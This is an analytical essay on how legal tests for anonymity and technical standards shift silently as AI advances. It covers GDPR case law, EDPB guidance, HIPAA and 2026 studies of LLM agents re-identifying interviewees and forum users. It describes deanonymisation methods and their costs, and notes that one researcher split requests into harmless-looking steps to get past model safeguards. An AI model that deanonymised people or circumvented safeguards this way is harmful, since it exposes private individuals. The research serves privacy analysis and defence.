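# Legal Definitions That Shift as AI Capabilities Advance

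## How a legal test can change when nobody amends it

The scope of many laws depends on what people can do with current technology. Whether data is anonymous or a safety precaution is adequate, for example, depends on the wording of the statute and on what tools exist, what they cost and who has them. When the tools improve, the scope of the law can change even if its wording does not. Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is now having this effect in several fields of law.

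A university might have published a set of interviews with scientists in 2019, after removing names and employers. If nobody was reasonably likely to identify the speakers, the transcripts were anonymous under EU law and the rules on personal data did not apply to them. By 2026 a reader could give such a transcript to an AI agent, a language model that searches the web and works through several steps unaided. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, did this with 24 interviews in which scientists appeared to mention published work, and linked six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than half a dollar and took about four minutes. The experiment is evidence of what identification costs, though it is not itself a case of lost anonymity, because the interviewees had agreed to the release of their transcripts. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which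 brings together the EU's data protection authorities, says in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) that once identification is no longer unlikely, anonymous data becomes personal again and whoever controls it is responsible for its use. The university's transcripts would then be subject to rules that did not apply to them when they were published.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish between rules and standards. A rule specifies in advance what the law requires, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour or a list of banned substances. A standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, relies on a word like "reasonable", and someone has to work out later what it required in a particular case.

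Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguished the two by when they get their content. A rule gets it before people act, and a standard gets it afterwards. This distinction is separate from complexity, since a rule may be one number or fifty pages of tables. Rules typically cost more to create because somebody has to settle the answers in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use because a person deciding how to act must guess at the answer, and a court must work it out after the event. When people can cheaply find out how a rule applies to their plans, they are also more likely to follow it.

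Drafting a rule takes work once and saves work each time somebody consults it, so a rule is most worthwhile if it lasts. Fast technical change shortens its life. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), which applies Kaplow's scheme to technology regulation, treats the clarity of rules as a liability in such conditions because the expense of rulemaking hinders adaptation. It says judge-made law and broadly worded statutes can often respond better.

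Advances in technology can change the results a standard gives, and they can also make a rule serve its purpose less well. Suppose that brakes improve a great deal. Under a standard of reasonable speed, a court might now accept 70 kilometres an hour on a road where it would once have convicted the driver, although the wording of the standard is the same. The 50 limit still gives the result it always gave, but the legislature chose it with the old stopping distances in mind. The number was a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for the danger that the legislature cared about, and it no longer tracks that danger as well as it did. Kaplow calls this mismatch over- and underinclusiveness, meaning that a rule catches conduct it has no good reason to catch or misses conduct it should catch. A fixed number of computing operations, used to identify the AI models that need oversight, can become a worse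 proxy in the same way.

The two kinds of change also hurt different people. Under a standard, the people the law regulates risk having their legal position change without notice. A fixed number keeps their position secure, but the public may be harmed if the law still uses a threshold that no longer matters.

Legislatures often try to avoid this choice by referring to something outside the statute that they expect to change, such as "the state of the art". This kind of reference point is called a moving baseline. It is a standard in Kaplow's sense because its content is supplied later, but most of that content comes from engineers and scientists, and judges and officials find out what those experts think. In a case about a nuclear reactor, a German court considered whether a parliament may delegate this much.

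### The Kalkar decision

In December 1972 the German licensing authorities granted a first partial construction permit for the SNR-300, a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued to have the licence revoked. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, the authorities could license a plant only if the applicant took every precaution necessary in the light of existing science and technology. The Act did not list these precautions. A local court dismissed the claim, but the higher administrative court of North Rhine-Westphalia considered plutonium too dangerous to regulate with such an open clause. It thought parliament had to set more concrete criteria for breeder reactors, and it referred the question to the Federal Constitutional Court.

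In *Kalkar Case 1*, decided on 8 August 1978, the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the challenged clause and distinguished three standards by which a legislature can tie a law to technical progress. All three use undefined terms and leave agencies and courts to decide what those terms mean and keep that meaning current. The standards differ in how closely they follow the latest knowledge.

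The lowest level is the "generally accepted rules of technology". To apply it, an agency or court need only establish what most practitioners think. Schmitz explains in *Conceptualising the Legal Notion of 'State of the Art'* that a technique at this level must have proved itself in practice, but need not be the best one available. The idea comes from building law, where the Prussian legal code of 1794 already required builders to follow the recognised rules of their craft. The standard changes as the profession's views change, and individuals have to keep up with their colleagues. The Court acknowledged the disadvantage that the law lags behind developing technology.

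"State of the art" (*Stand der Technik*) drops the requirement of general recognition and practical confirmation. It sets the benchmark at the front of technical development, so an operator has to keep up with the leaders of the field, whatever the majority does. Courts and authorities also have a harder job, because they have no prevailing practice to look up and must, as Schmitz puts it, enter into the disputes of the technicians.

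The Atomic Energy Act used the third and most demanding standard, the "state of science and technology". This standard includes the latest scientific knowledge, even if nobody can yet put it into practice. If scientists consider a precaution necessary but engineers cannot yet provide it, the plant should not get a licence. The applicant therefore has to follow research as well as industry. The licensing authority does too, because the Court left it to the executive to assess the risks and constantly adjust the safety measures. The Court thought the executive was better equipped to do this than parliament.

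German practice has since attached further consequences to the choice of legal test. The table follows *Technische Regeln im Spannungsfeld zwischen Selbstverwaltung und gesetzlichen Vorgaben* (2005), an article in energie | wasser-praxis, a trade journal for the gas and water industries.

| Yardstick | Whose view decides | Weight of cost | Who mostly writes the detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generally accepted rules of technology | The prevailing view among experts, users, consumers and public bodies | Considered as part of proportionality | Private standards bodies |
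| State of the art | The prevailing view among leading experts | Secondary in some areas, depending on the aim of the statute | Public-law committees or the authorities themselves |
| State of science and technology | Leading experts in science and technology, on the newest defensible findings | None in averting danger; ranks below safety in precaution | Public-law committees or the authorities themselves |

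The three levels are alternatives, but a single protective measure can also pass through them as it ages. Schmitz cites a description of this process by TeleTrusT, a German IT security association. A measure begins as scientific knowledge, becomes state of the art when it reaches the market, and turns into a generally accepted rule as it spreads. Eventually it loses recognition and no longer meets any of the three levels. A firm that installs an advanced safeguard and never updates it will therefore drop to lower levels over time. Lawyers outside Germany use "state of the art" for any of the three levels, and EU statutes commonly leave the term undefined.

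The Court accepted the open clause mainly for safety reasons. It reasoned that wording open to future developments serves as "a dynamic protection of fundamental rights" (in the English translation), whereas rigid rules would hold back both technical development and the safeguards themselves. It tolerated some legal uncertainty where the alternative was an impractical regulation or none at all. But the Court attached conditions. Parliament had to make the fundamental decision whether to permit nuclear energy, and had done so by statute. If unforeseen developments later put such a decision in question, the constitution may oblige the legislature to examine it again.

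It is less clear how far this reasoning applies beyond reactors. Under the Atomic Energy Act, new knowledge mostly leads to more protection for people living near the plant, and the uncertainty falls on an operator who has applied for a licence. Some other statutes use similar wording, but under them progress brings new people under a duty or takes a defence away from them, so the safety argument is weaker. A licensing decision also tells the operator whether the plant meets the changing standard on a particular day, while most people who have to judge whether a dataset is anonymous never get such an answer.

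### Possible, affordable, available

A legal test based on what technology can do may depend on any of three facts: whether something is possible, what it costs, and how widely people can obtain it. EU industrial emissions law combines all three in one definition. According to Schmitz, a technique counts as "available" only if it is technically viable at the scale the industry needs, economically viable, and reasonably accessible to the operator. The EDPB distinguishes similar factors when it considers how somebody might identify a person from data. It excludes methods that are impossible or would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. Access is a separate factor, and a company has access to a technique it cannot run itself if it could easily hire a firm to do so.

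The three facts change at different speeds. Possibility can change overnight, after one successful demonstration anywhere, and it seldom changes back. Cost usually falls gradually, so it is hard to say when an effort stopped being disproportionate. Availability depends on suppliers' decisions. It jumps when a developer publishes an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. It may shrink if a company withdraws an online service, but nobody can recall copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

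Li's experiment shows why the distinction matters. A patient specialist could always have matched an interview to a scientific paper by reading around the subject, so what was possible hardly changed, but the cost and skill required fell steeply. The attack worked about as well when Li typed requests into ordinary consumer chat services, without writing any code. The transcripts would always have been covered by a law that depended on bare possibility, but only recently by one that depended on cost or access.

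Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 synthetic interviews around real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five strongest model set-ups named the right person in 47 to 48 per cent of cases. Two of the five ran on open-weight models, so an attacker need not depend on a company that could refuse the request. The people in the study had left unusually rich traces online, so the rate is a poor estimate of the risk for an average interviewee.

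### What counts as a silent shift

A silent shift is a change in what a legal definition covers without any change to its text or any official decision. It takes two forms, which match the two halves of the speed-limit example. Under a standard, the same object is classified differently at a later date. Under a fixed number, each object's classification stays the same, but the kind of object that meets the definition changes. For instance, a number that once covered only exceptional products may later cover ordinary ones.

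The familiar ways of changing law all involve an institution. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) lists amendment, repeal and reinterpretation, and describes law as updating "automatically" through such processes. The updates are automatic only for someone who follows the law as it stands, since a parliament still has to vote or a court has to rule. Either act leaves a dated document that people can read and contest, but there is no such document when a legal test shifts only because AI capabilities have advanced.

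A silent shift can be confused with a court changing its mind, because the first visible sign of either may be a surprising judgment. One way to tell them apart is to ask how today's court would decide the old facts, including the old technology. If it would reach the same decision as before, the law's meaning has stayed the same and the circumstances have changed; otherwise, the court has reinterpreted the law. Both can happen in the same field within a few years. The EDPB, explaining why the 2014 guidance on anonymisation needed an update, lists the case law of the EU's Court of Justice alongside developments in AI and other technology. The case law is reinterpretation, while the technological developments can produce silent shifts that would have occurred even without new judgments from the Court.

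Deliberate vagueness also differs from a silent shift. A legislature that writes "necessary precaution" knows that it is leaving a gap and expects officials to fill it. Vagueness makes the answer uncertain at a given moment, whereas in a silent shift the answer changes over time and may be clear both before and after. For example, everyone might have agreed in 2019 that the university's transcripts were anonymous and agree now that they are not. A vague word can also go unchanged for decades if no technology affects how it applies. The two often occur together, and then much depends on whether anyone has the job of checking. The Atomic Energy Act had a licensing authority for that purpose. For anonymised data, the EDPB recommends periodic reassessment as good practice, but it says in a footnote to the draft guidelines that it does not expect a new assessment from anyone who cleared a dataset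 under the 2014 guidance.

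## When data counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data. A company that holds anonymous data therefore needs no legal basis to use it, doesn't have to give anyone a copy and can keep it indefinitely. The company usually decides for itself whether its data is anonymous, and it has an obvious interest in deciding that it is.

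Under Article 4(1) of the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a human being whom somebody has identified or could identify. A person is identifiable if somebody can identify them directly or indirectly, for instance from a name, a number, location data or some feature of their physical, economic or social identity. Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, covers how difficult identification can be before a person no longer counts as identifiable, which Article 4(1) does not specify. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but recitals create no duties of their own.

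Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify a person, either by the controller (whoever decides why and how to process the data) or by someone else. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as cost and time, given the technology available at the time of the processing and technological developments. The GDPR counts storage as processing, so whether data is anonymous can change as technology advances, for as long as anyone keeps the file.

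A person can also be identified without being named. According to the EDPB, identification means distinguishing a person from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. The draft guidelines give the example of a street under video surveillance where many passers-by wear black suits and many walk dogs, but only one does both. That combination identifies the person. Likewise, an advertising firm that recognises a visitor by their browser settings has identified the visitor.

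### Whose knowledge counts

Often one party holds data and another holds the information needed to identify the person it is about. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) first dealt with this problem at length in *Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (C-582/14), decided in October 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician and privacy campaigner, objected to the logs that federal government websites kept of their visitors. The logs included visitors' IP addresses, many of which were dynamic, meaning that a computer gets a new one each time it connects to the internet. The government could not identify a visitor from such an address, but the visitor's internet provider could, because it knew which customer had used the address at that moment.

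The Court held that data could be personal even if no single party held all the information needed to identify someone. The test was whether the government was reasonably likely to combine its logs with the provider's records. It would not be if the law prohibited identification, or if identification took so much time, money and labour that the risk appeared insignificant in practice. German law did not let the provider give the customer's name directly to a website operator. After a cyberattack, however, the operator could go to the competent authority, which could obtain the name from the provider and bring a prosecution. The dynamic address was personal data for an operator that had such a legal way to identify the customer.

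This result had little to do with technology. A faster computer would not have helped the government, but different rules on access to providers' records might have changed the outcome. What counts as anonymous under EU data protection law can therefore change with legislation in other fields as well as with new tools.

The CJEU's *EDPS v SRB* (2025) concerned a recipient that had no such route. In 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, put the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution. It then had to decide whether to compensate former shareholders and creditors, and invited them to comment through a form once they had proved who they were and what they had owned. The SRB sent some of the comments to Deloitte, which it had hired to carry out a valuation. Each comment had a code instead of a name, and only the SRB could match the codes to the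 people. The comments were therefore pseudonymised data, which has no direct identifiers but can be linked back to people by anyone with the additional information.

Several commenters complained that the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, found that the SRB had broken its duty to inform them. In April 2023 the EU's General Court annulled that finding because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify the commenters. On 4 September 2025 the CJEU set the General Court's judgment aside and sent the case back.

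The EDPS had argued that pseudonymised data remains personal for everyone as long as the additional information exists. The Court rejected this, holding that the data may be anonymous for a recipient who cannot reverse the pseudonymisation and has no other means of identification reasonably likely to be used. The Court also rejected the SRB's argument about its duty to inform. A body that collects personal data must tell people at the time of collection who will receive it, and the comments were then personal data for the SRB. Whether Deloitte could later identify the people who commented was irrelevant to that duty.

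The same file can therefore be personal for its sender and anonymous for its recipient. The law aims to control what somebody could do to a person with the information, and that differs between the two. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB limits which recipients can benefit from this distinction. A research institute that receives coded patient records from a hospital and decides for itself how to use them may rely on its own inability to identify the patients. But an agency that analyses customer records on behalf of a retailer has to judge identifiability from the retailer's perspective, since companies could otherwise avoid the GDPR by outsourcing.

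A holder must also consider who may receive the data next. According to the EDPB, if a holder is reasonably likely to pass the data on, and nobody can rule out that the recipient has means reasonably likely to be used for identification, the data is personal for the transfer. It then becomes personal for the holder too, even if the holder could never have identified anyone. The EDPB bases this on *EDPS v SRB* and an earlier judgment about vehicle identification numbers. Published data may reach very capable recipients. In *OC v Commission*, the Court had to decide whether an official press release contained personal data, and it took into account that investigative journalists, who have better research skills than the average reader, would receive it.

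What protects data affects how long it stays anonymous. Deloitte lacked the table that linked codes to names, and a more capable AI model would not have supplied it. Data protected by a well-kept secret like this may stay anonymous for a long time. The interviews that Li's agent matched to publications were safe only because searching took effort, and that protection weakens as searching gets easier. Many real files depend on both kinds of protection. For example, a code may hide a former shareholder's name while the comment itself mentions a job, a town and the year of an inheritance.

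### How unlikely is "insignificant"?

The law tolerates a likelihood of identification that is insignificant in reality, though neither the Court nor the EDPB has set a numerical threshold. Under the case law, the likelihood may be insignificant because identification is impossible, would take disproportionate effort, or is banned by law.

Advances in AI most directly affect what counts as disproportionate effort, which depends largely on the price of skilled reading and searching. A legal ban stays in force when a new model appears, but the EDPB treats obedience to the law only as a general assumption, which evidence of a concrete risk can rebut. Such evidence might show that nobody enforces the ban effectively, that the gains from breaking it outweigh the costs and risks, or that people have broken it in comparable situations. Cheap tools affect all three, since they make an offence less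 expensive and open it to people whom no authority is watching. The EDPB gives contractual promises even less weight, accepting them only as a complement to technical measures, because the parties can revise or ignore them.

In one of its examples, a media company wants to give a public authority information that nobody can trace to individuals without material on the company's own servers. The authority obeys the law and will not break into the servers, so the information is anonymous from the authority's perspective. But criminals abroad might intercept the transfer, and several media companies have already suffered break-ins. Because the company's network security is out of date, the same criminals could probably obtain the material on the servers too, so the information is not anonymous from their perspective. The company decides to improve its security before it tests again.

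The likelihood of identification must be insignificant for every person in the dataset. If a technique identifies only twenty patients with rare diseases in a dataset of 10,000, its success rate is 0.2 per cent, but under the EDPB's guidance the holder must treat all 10,000 records as personal data unless it handles those twenty separately from the rest. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a whole dataset is anonymous.

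### Looking ahead, and the question of motive

Paragraph 29 of the draft guidelines lists the objective factors that determine whether somebody is likely to use a given means. They include the properties of the data, such as how unusual and precise the records are, and the context of the release, including any effective and permanent limits on access. The assessor must also consider what additional information exists, how likely others are to obtain it, and how much time and money that would take. The last factor is the technology available at the time of the processing, "as well as reasonably foreseeable technological developments".

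Recital 26 mentions only "technological developments". By adding foreseeability, the EDPB spares data holders from guessing at breakthroughs nobody expects, but makes clear that a test against today's tools is not enough. The paragraph does not specify how many years ahead the assessor must look. The EDPB's predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, suggested in its 2007 opinion on the concept of personal data that the horizon should match the planned storage period, so someone who keeps data for ten years should consider what may be possible in the ninth. That works for a hospital archive with a deletion date, but a dataset on the public internet has no end date from which to set the horizon.

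A foreseeability test probably requires more of data holders now than it did a decade ago. In 2014 few people anticipated software that reads an interview, guesses who the speaker is and checks the guess online. Anyone who releases interviews at the end of 2026 knows that such software exists and that its price has been falling. They could hardly defend the release by arguing that that year's software happened not to identify the speakers.

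The EDPB also cautions against using "lack of motivation" as a factor when holders argue that nobody would bother to identify the people in their data. Motives are hard to prove and can change, and identification may happen by accident or because an outside party compels it. The assessor should instead consider how valuable the identified data would be to the person identifying it, to the extent that this value offsets the cost and effort, and the risks that person would run. When an attempt took days of expert work, only a valuable target justified it. Now that an attempt can cost less than half a dollar, a marketer's interest in somebody's hobbies or simple curiosity about a neighbour may be reason enough.

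The EDPB offers two ways to carry out the assessment. In the contextual approach, the data holder works out what each relevant party could do to identify people in the data. Possible parties range from colleagues and former partners to intelligence agencies and cybercriminals, though not all of them matter in every case. In the simplified approach, the holder ignores the differences between parties and asks whether anyone could identify the people. Both approaches use three technical criteria. The data should contain no combination of attributes that is unique to one individual, nobody should be able to link it to records about the same person elsewhere, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. If the data meets all three criteria, it is anonymous; otherwise, it needs further analysis.

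The simplified approach is stricter than the law requires, and the EDPB presents it as a voluntary way to err on the side of caution. It is also likely to remain reliable for longer, because a contextual assessment relies on many estimates of what other people can do and what resources they would need, and a new model can make those estimates wrong.

### When anonymous data becomes personal again

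Under paragraph 35 of the draft guidelines, data can stop being anonymous. The EDPB observes there that re-identification typically becomes more likely over time, as techniques improve and more information becomes available. In footnote 3, however, it does not expect holders to reassess datasets they cleared under the Working Party's 2014 opinion.

The two passages are consistent if the footnote is about the change in guidance. A company that followed the official method at the time should not have to start again because the authorities have rewritten their criteria. Paragraph 35 is about a change in what people can do. On this reading, the new criteria would not affect the status of a dataset cleared in 2015, but new technology could.

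The footnote is still misguided in practice. The EDPB lets holders of the oldest clearances skip a reassessment, but those clearances most need one because they rest on the oldest assumptions about technology. If the data has since become personal, those holders are processing it without having considered a legal ground, a retention period or the rights of the people in it. The footnote is also more lenient than the 2014 opinion it refers to, in which the Working Party warned controllers that anonymisation was not a one-off exercise and that they should reassess the risks regularly. A company that has not revisited its dataset since then has arguably not followed that opinion.

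The authorities may have had little choice but to call reassessment good practice instead of a duty. The GDPR obliges controllers to review their safeguards, but it does not apply to anonymous data, so the holder of such data has no GDPR duty to check whether it is still anonymous. The duty begins only once the data has become personal, which the holder will not discover without checking. Similarly, the EDPB avoids calling the holder a "controller" during the assessment, because whether there is a controller depends on the result. On liability, it refers to *Deutsche Wohnen*, a 2023 judgment in which the Court of Justice allowed fines only for intentional or negligent infringements. A holder who relied on footnote 3 would have a reasonable argument against a finding of negligence, but a fine is only one possible consequence, and the data would still be personal.

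Some events give a holder a clear occasion to reassess. If hackers steal the key to a pseudonymised dataset, the EDPB expects the organisation that suffered the incident to work out whether it must notify the authority and the people affected. But when a developer releases a model that can re-identify people in the dataset without the key, no particular organisation has suffered an incident, and no one has to notify anybody. The EDPB also wants the anonymising controller to document its tests and keep the documentation. This may help, because a later reader could see which assumptions the conclusion depended on.

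The guidelines are still a draft. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 for public consultation and could yet reword the footnote.

### The attempt to rewrite the definition

While the authorities were preparing this guidance, the EU's legislators were arguing over the definition itself. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025), a proposal of 19 November 2025 to simplify several digital laws, included an addition to Article 4(1), which the National Law Review reproduces. Under the addition, information would not be personal for an entity that could not identify the individual by means it was reasonably likely to use, even if another party could. Nor would it become personal for that entity merely because a potential later recipient had such means.

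The Commission presented the change as a response to the case law, and the first two sentences resemble *EDPS v SRB*. The third goes further and contradicts the view that data becomes personal for a holder who is likely to pass it to somebody able to identify the people in it. A company unable to identify anyone in a file could have treated it as anonymous until selling it to buyers with better tools. What counts as anonymous would still have changed under the Commission's text as AI tools became cheap and common, because the means an entity is reasonably likely to use would have grown, but the test would have considered fewer parties' abilities.

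A second proposed provision, Article 41a, would have let the Commission adopt measures specifying when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain entities, after assessing the state of the art. Shifts in the definition would have been easier to notice, because a dated official text would have recorded them. The drawback was that the Commission, which also promotes the European data economy, would have decided a question that independent authorities now decide.

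The data protection board and the EDPS urged the legislators not to adopt the new definition in a joint opinion. A paper by the Council of the EU, where the national governments sit, dates the opinion to 11 February 2026. According to the legal news site Lexgo's summary of the opinion, a narrower definition might encourage controllers to set up structures that place them outside the GDPR while people's data remains exposed. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White, 2026) quotes Wojciech Wiewiórowski, who heads the EDPS, as warning that the changes "would significantly narrow the concept of personal data".

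The governments also had doubts about the new definition. A leaked draft of 20 February, reported by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, already omitted it. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note of 17 April, attributes the deletion to a majority of delegations and describes a replacement, Article 29a. This article would move part of Recital 26 into the binding text, including the reference to means reasonably likely to be used. It would also require the data protection board to issue an opinion on when pseudonymisation effectively prevents others from identifying a person. The opinion would not directly bind companies or national authorities, but it could lead to a binding decision in a particular case.

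Some member states disagreed about the definition. Tar (2026), in *Trio of EU countries differ over personal data definition in Digital Omnibus*, reported in August that Germany and Sweden still wanted to exclude information from the privacy rules when an organisation cannot identify the person, whereas Portugal wanted no change. On 21 October 2026 the Council settled its negotiating position, which White reports keeps the existing definition and adds provisions on pseudonymisation. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. Because the position also covers cookies and much else, their votes are weak evidence of what they think about the definition. Rudl also suspects that the definition is unchanged only on the surface, since the Council wants the new pseudonymisation rules to make AI training easier.

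Critics from the other side think the Council changed too little. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained in June, before the final position, that the governments were giving more interpretive power to the same regulators whose strict readings had made reform necessary. The complaint has some merit, because if the statute stays as it is and the board explains how to apply it, the practical meaning of "insignificant" will depend heavily on the board's opinions. Those opinions are at least public, and the board can revise them faster than the legislature can amend a regulation.

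The European Parliament has not yet taken a position. Its negotiators presented a first draft report on 13 July (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*), and members then tabled amendments. The campaign group noyb, which opposes the reform, graded more than 1,000 of them in its *Ranking* of 12 October and found that those from the centre-right European People's Party included limits on the scope of protection. On 19 November a coalition of civil society groups, trade unions, academics and companies urged legislators not to weaken established concepts (LDH, 2026, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*). Rudl expects Parliament to take a position in February 2027. Negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission can begin only then, so the old definition will apply for some time, and a narrower one could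 still return.

### The American alternative for health data

In the US, the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies to most healthcare providers, to health insurers and to firms that handle patient data for them. It stops protecting patient information once an organisation has de-identified it, either by following a rule or by meeting a standard.

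The Safe Harbor route requires an organisation to remove 18 types of identifiers. They include names, telephone and fax numbers, email addresses, social security numbers, medical record numbers, full-face photographs, and all dates more precise than a year that relate directly to the patient. The first three digits of a postal code may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover, and ages above 89 must go into a single category. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that someone could use the remaining information to identify a patient.

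A hospital clerk can apply the list without training in statistics, and it would give nearly the same answer today as in 2005. It covers fax numbers but not writing style or an unusual sequence of treatments that the patient has also described in an online forum. As such details become easier to match, a file can meet the requirements exactly and still protect patients less each year. The rule has shifted in effect without being rewritten, because the files that qualify are no longer as safe as those the drafters had in mind.

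Two parts of the Safe Harbor could in principle adapt to new technology. The last of the 18 entries covers any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code, which might come to include once-obscure details as search improves. The actual knowledge requirement could also have had this effect, but the Department of Health and Human Services interpreted it narrowly in its 2012 guidance. Under that guidance, an organisation does not have actual knowledge about its own data merely because it knows of studies showing how to re-identify people. A hospital that reads about re-identification experiments with language models may therefore continue to rely on the list.

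The other route, Expert Determination, is a standard. A person with suitable statistical and scientific experience must find that the risk is "very small" that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient, using the information alone or with other reasonably available information. The expert must document the methods and results. "Very small", like "insignificant" in the EU, has no official number. The expert has to take current techniques and data sources into account, so the answer for the same file can change from one year to the next.

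However, it changes only when someone asks an expert again, because the Privacy Rule sets no expiry date for a determination. According to the department's guidance, some experts limit their certificates to a fixed period because technology and the availability of information change. When such a certificate expires, the organisation needs an expert to consider whether future releases require different treatment. In the department's view, expiry does not by itself mean that data already released is no longer adequately protected.

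Suppose a hospital gave outside researchers a file of treatment notes in 2018, and an AI agent can now match some of the notes to forum posts. If the hospital used HIPAA's Safe Harbor method and knew of no such danger at the time, the file remains de-identified. If it relied on an expert's three-year certificate, it must get a new opinion before sending another batch, but the researchers can keep the first batch. Under the GDPR, a European research institute with the same file would now hold personal data if someone is reasonably likely to use such an agent to identify the patients. The patients would regain their rights over the notes, and the institute might not know it had obligations to them.

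## What language models can re-identify, and what follows for the test

Whether anyone is reasonably likely to identify the people in a file depends heavily on what an attempt costs and how often it succeeds. Researchers published measurements of both in 2026. Re-identification is much older. Sweeney calculated in 2000 that a postal code, gender and date of birth together single out about 87 per cent of Americans, and Narayanan and Shmatikov later matched anonymised Netflix film ratings to public profiles on IMDb. Both used data already arranged in columns. To find out who wrote a set of forum posts or gave an interview, somebody still had to read the text, and few people would do that just to identify a stranger.

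Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested whether a language model could identify people from their online posts. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so that the model's guesses could be checked against known names. A model condensed each user's posts into a profile of facts such as jobs, places and interests. The researchers removed names, user handles and links, then gave the profile to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

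Recall is the share of findable people whom an attack names correctly, which was 226 of 338 here, or 67 per cent. Precision is the share of the attack's answers that are right, which was 226 of 251, or 90 per cent. An attacker can usually raise precision, but lower recall, by ignoring the model's lower-confidence guesses.

In a larger experiment, the researchers worked in the opposite direction, starting from 987 LinkedIn profiles and looking for each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. A model extracted facts from the posts, a numerical comparison produced a shortlist of the 100 most similar accounts, and stronger models picked the best candidate and estimated how likely the match was to be correct. At 99 per cent precision, this method found 45.1 per cent of the accounts. An adaptation of the old Netflix method, which compared attributes such as employers, cities and programming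 languages, found 0.1 per cent. Without the step in which models assess the shortlist, the new method found only 4.4 per cent, so most of the improvement came from that step, which is close to ordinary reading and judgement.

The attack was much weaker on people who had revealed less. Lermen and colleagues also split Reddit users' film discussions into two sets and tried to match the users across them, using only the films mentioned and the opinions expressed. At 90 per cent precision, they matched 3.1 per cent of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, but 48.1 per cent of those who had mentioned ten or more.

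Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their accounts to their real names are probably easier to find than people who want to stay hidden, so the recall figures may be too high for the general population. The models' training data probably also included Hacker News and Reddit posts, but the researchers think memorization cannot explain all of the results, because the models did better when allowed to reason for longer.

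### When few people have a match

Everyone in the LinkedIn experiment had a Hacker News account to find. A real attacker seldom knows whether a target has one, and precision can fall sharply when most targets have no match.

A hypothetical attack targets 10,000 people. If a person has an account, the attack finds it 50 per cent of the time, returns a wrong one 5 per cent of the time and otherwise returns no match. If a person has no account, it still returns somebody else's 5 per cent of the time.

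| People who have an account | Correct matches | Wrong matches | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 100 | 50 | 500 | 9% |

In the middle row, 50 of the wrong matches concern people who have an account and 450 concern people who don't. Recall is 50 per cent in every row. In general, if *p* is the share of people with an account, *c* and *w* are the rates of correct and wrong matches among them, and *f* is the rate of false matches among everybody else, then

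precision = *pc* / (*pc* + *pw* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

As *p* shrinks, the last term dominates unless *f* is tiny. An attacker can reduce *f* by accepting only the most confident matches. Using Reddit histories split by date, Lermen and colleagues estimate that an attack could still reach 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision if only one person in 10,000 had a match.

That estimate is uncertain. To reach 90 per cent precision under those conditions, the attack could make only about one false match per million people without an account, but the researchers tested only about 5,000 such people. Even if the attack made no false matches among them, its true false-match rate could be as high as about six in 10,000. At that rate, a search through a million people with 100 real matches would produce nine correct names and about 600 wrong ones. The researchers call their conclusion a conjecture, which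 seems right.

The base rate protects people against mass searches more than against targeted ones. An employer who knows that one of its twelve chemists gave an interview has to consider only those twelve people. Wrong matches also do harm. Wen and Li looked at cases in which an agent had the right name in its search results but settled on a different answer. In 81.6 per cent of them, the agent named a specific person who had nothing to do with the interview.

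### Repetitions and defences

Lermen and colleagues also ran their agent on interviews with scientists whom Li had tried to re-identify a few weeks earlier. The interviews come from Anthropic Interviewer, a set of 1,250 interviews about work with AI that Anthropic released in December 2025. The researchers judged that the agent correctly identified nine of 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, while two other answers conflicted with the transcripts. Li had split the task into harmless-looking steps to get past the models' safeguards, but Lermen and colleagues found this unnecessary. Neither Li nor the later team could confirm the matches, because the public dataset contains no names.

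Two groups then used 2026 tools to search all 1,250 interviews. Wen and Li ran their agent up to four times on each promising transcript and counted a match only if the same person came up at least three times. They found 43 matches, or 3.4 per cent of the interviews. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, a May 2026 paper, used Li's attack and found 53. It also counted transcripts that led to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors, which may explain the higher number.

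An attacker may be able to identify an author without a search engine. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who had written it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55 per cent of about 15,000 confidential reviews written for a machine-learning conference in 2020. It identified the user behind 31 per cent of recent Reddit comments, against 17 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5, a model less than two months older. These results depend on how much of an author's writing the model has probably seen. Given 91 stories by writers unfamiliar to it, Opus 5.5 identified none of the authors.

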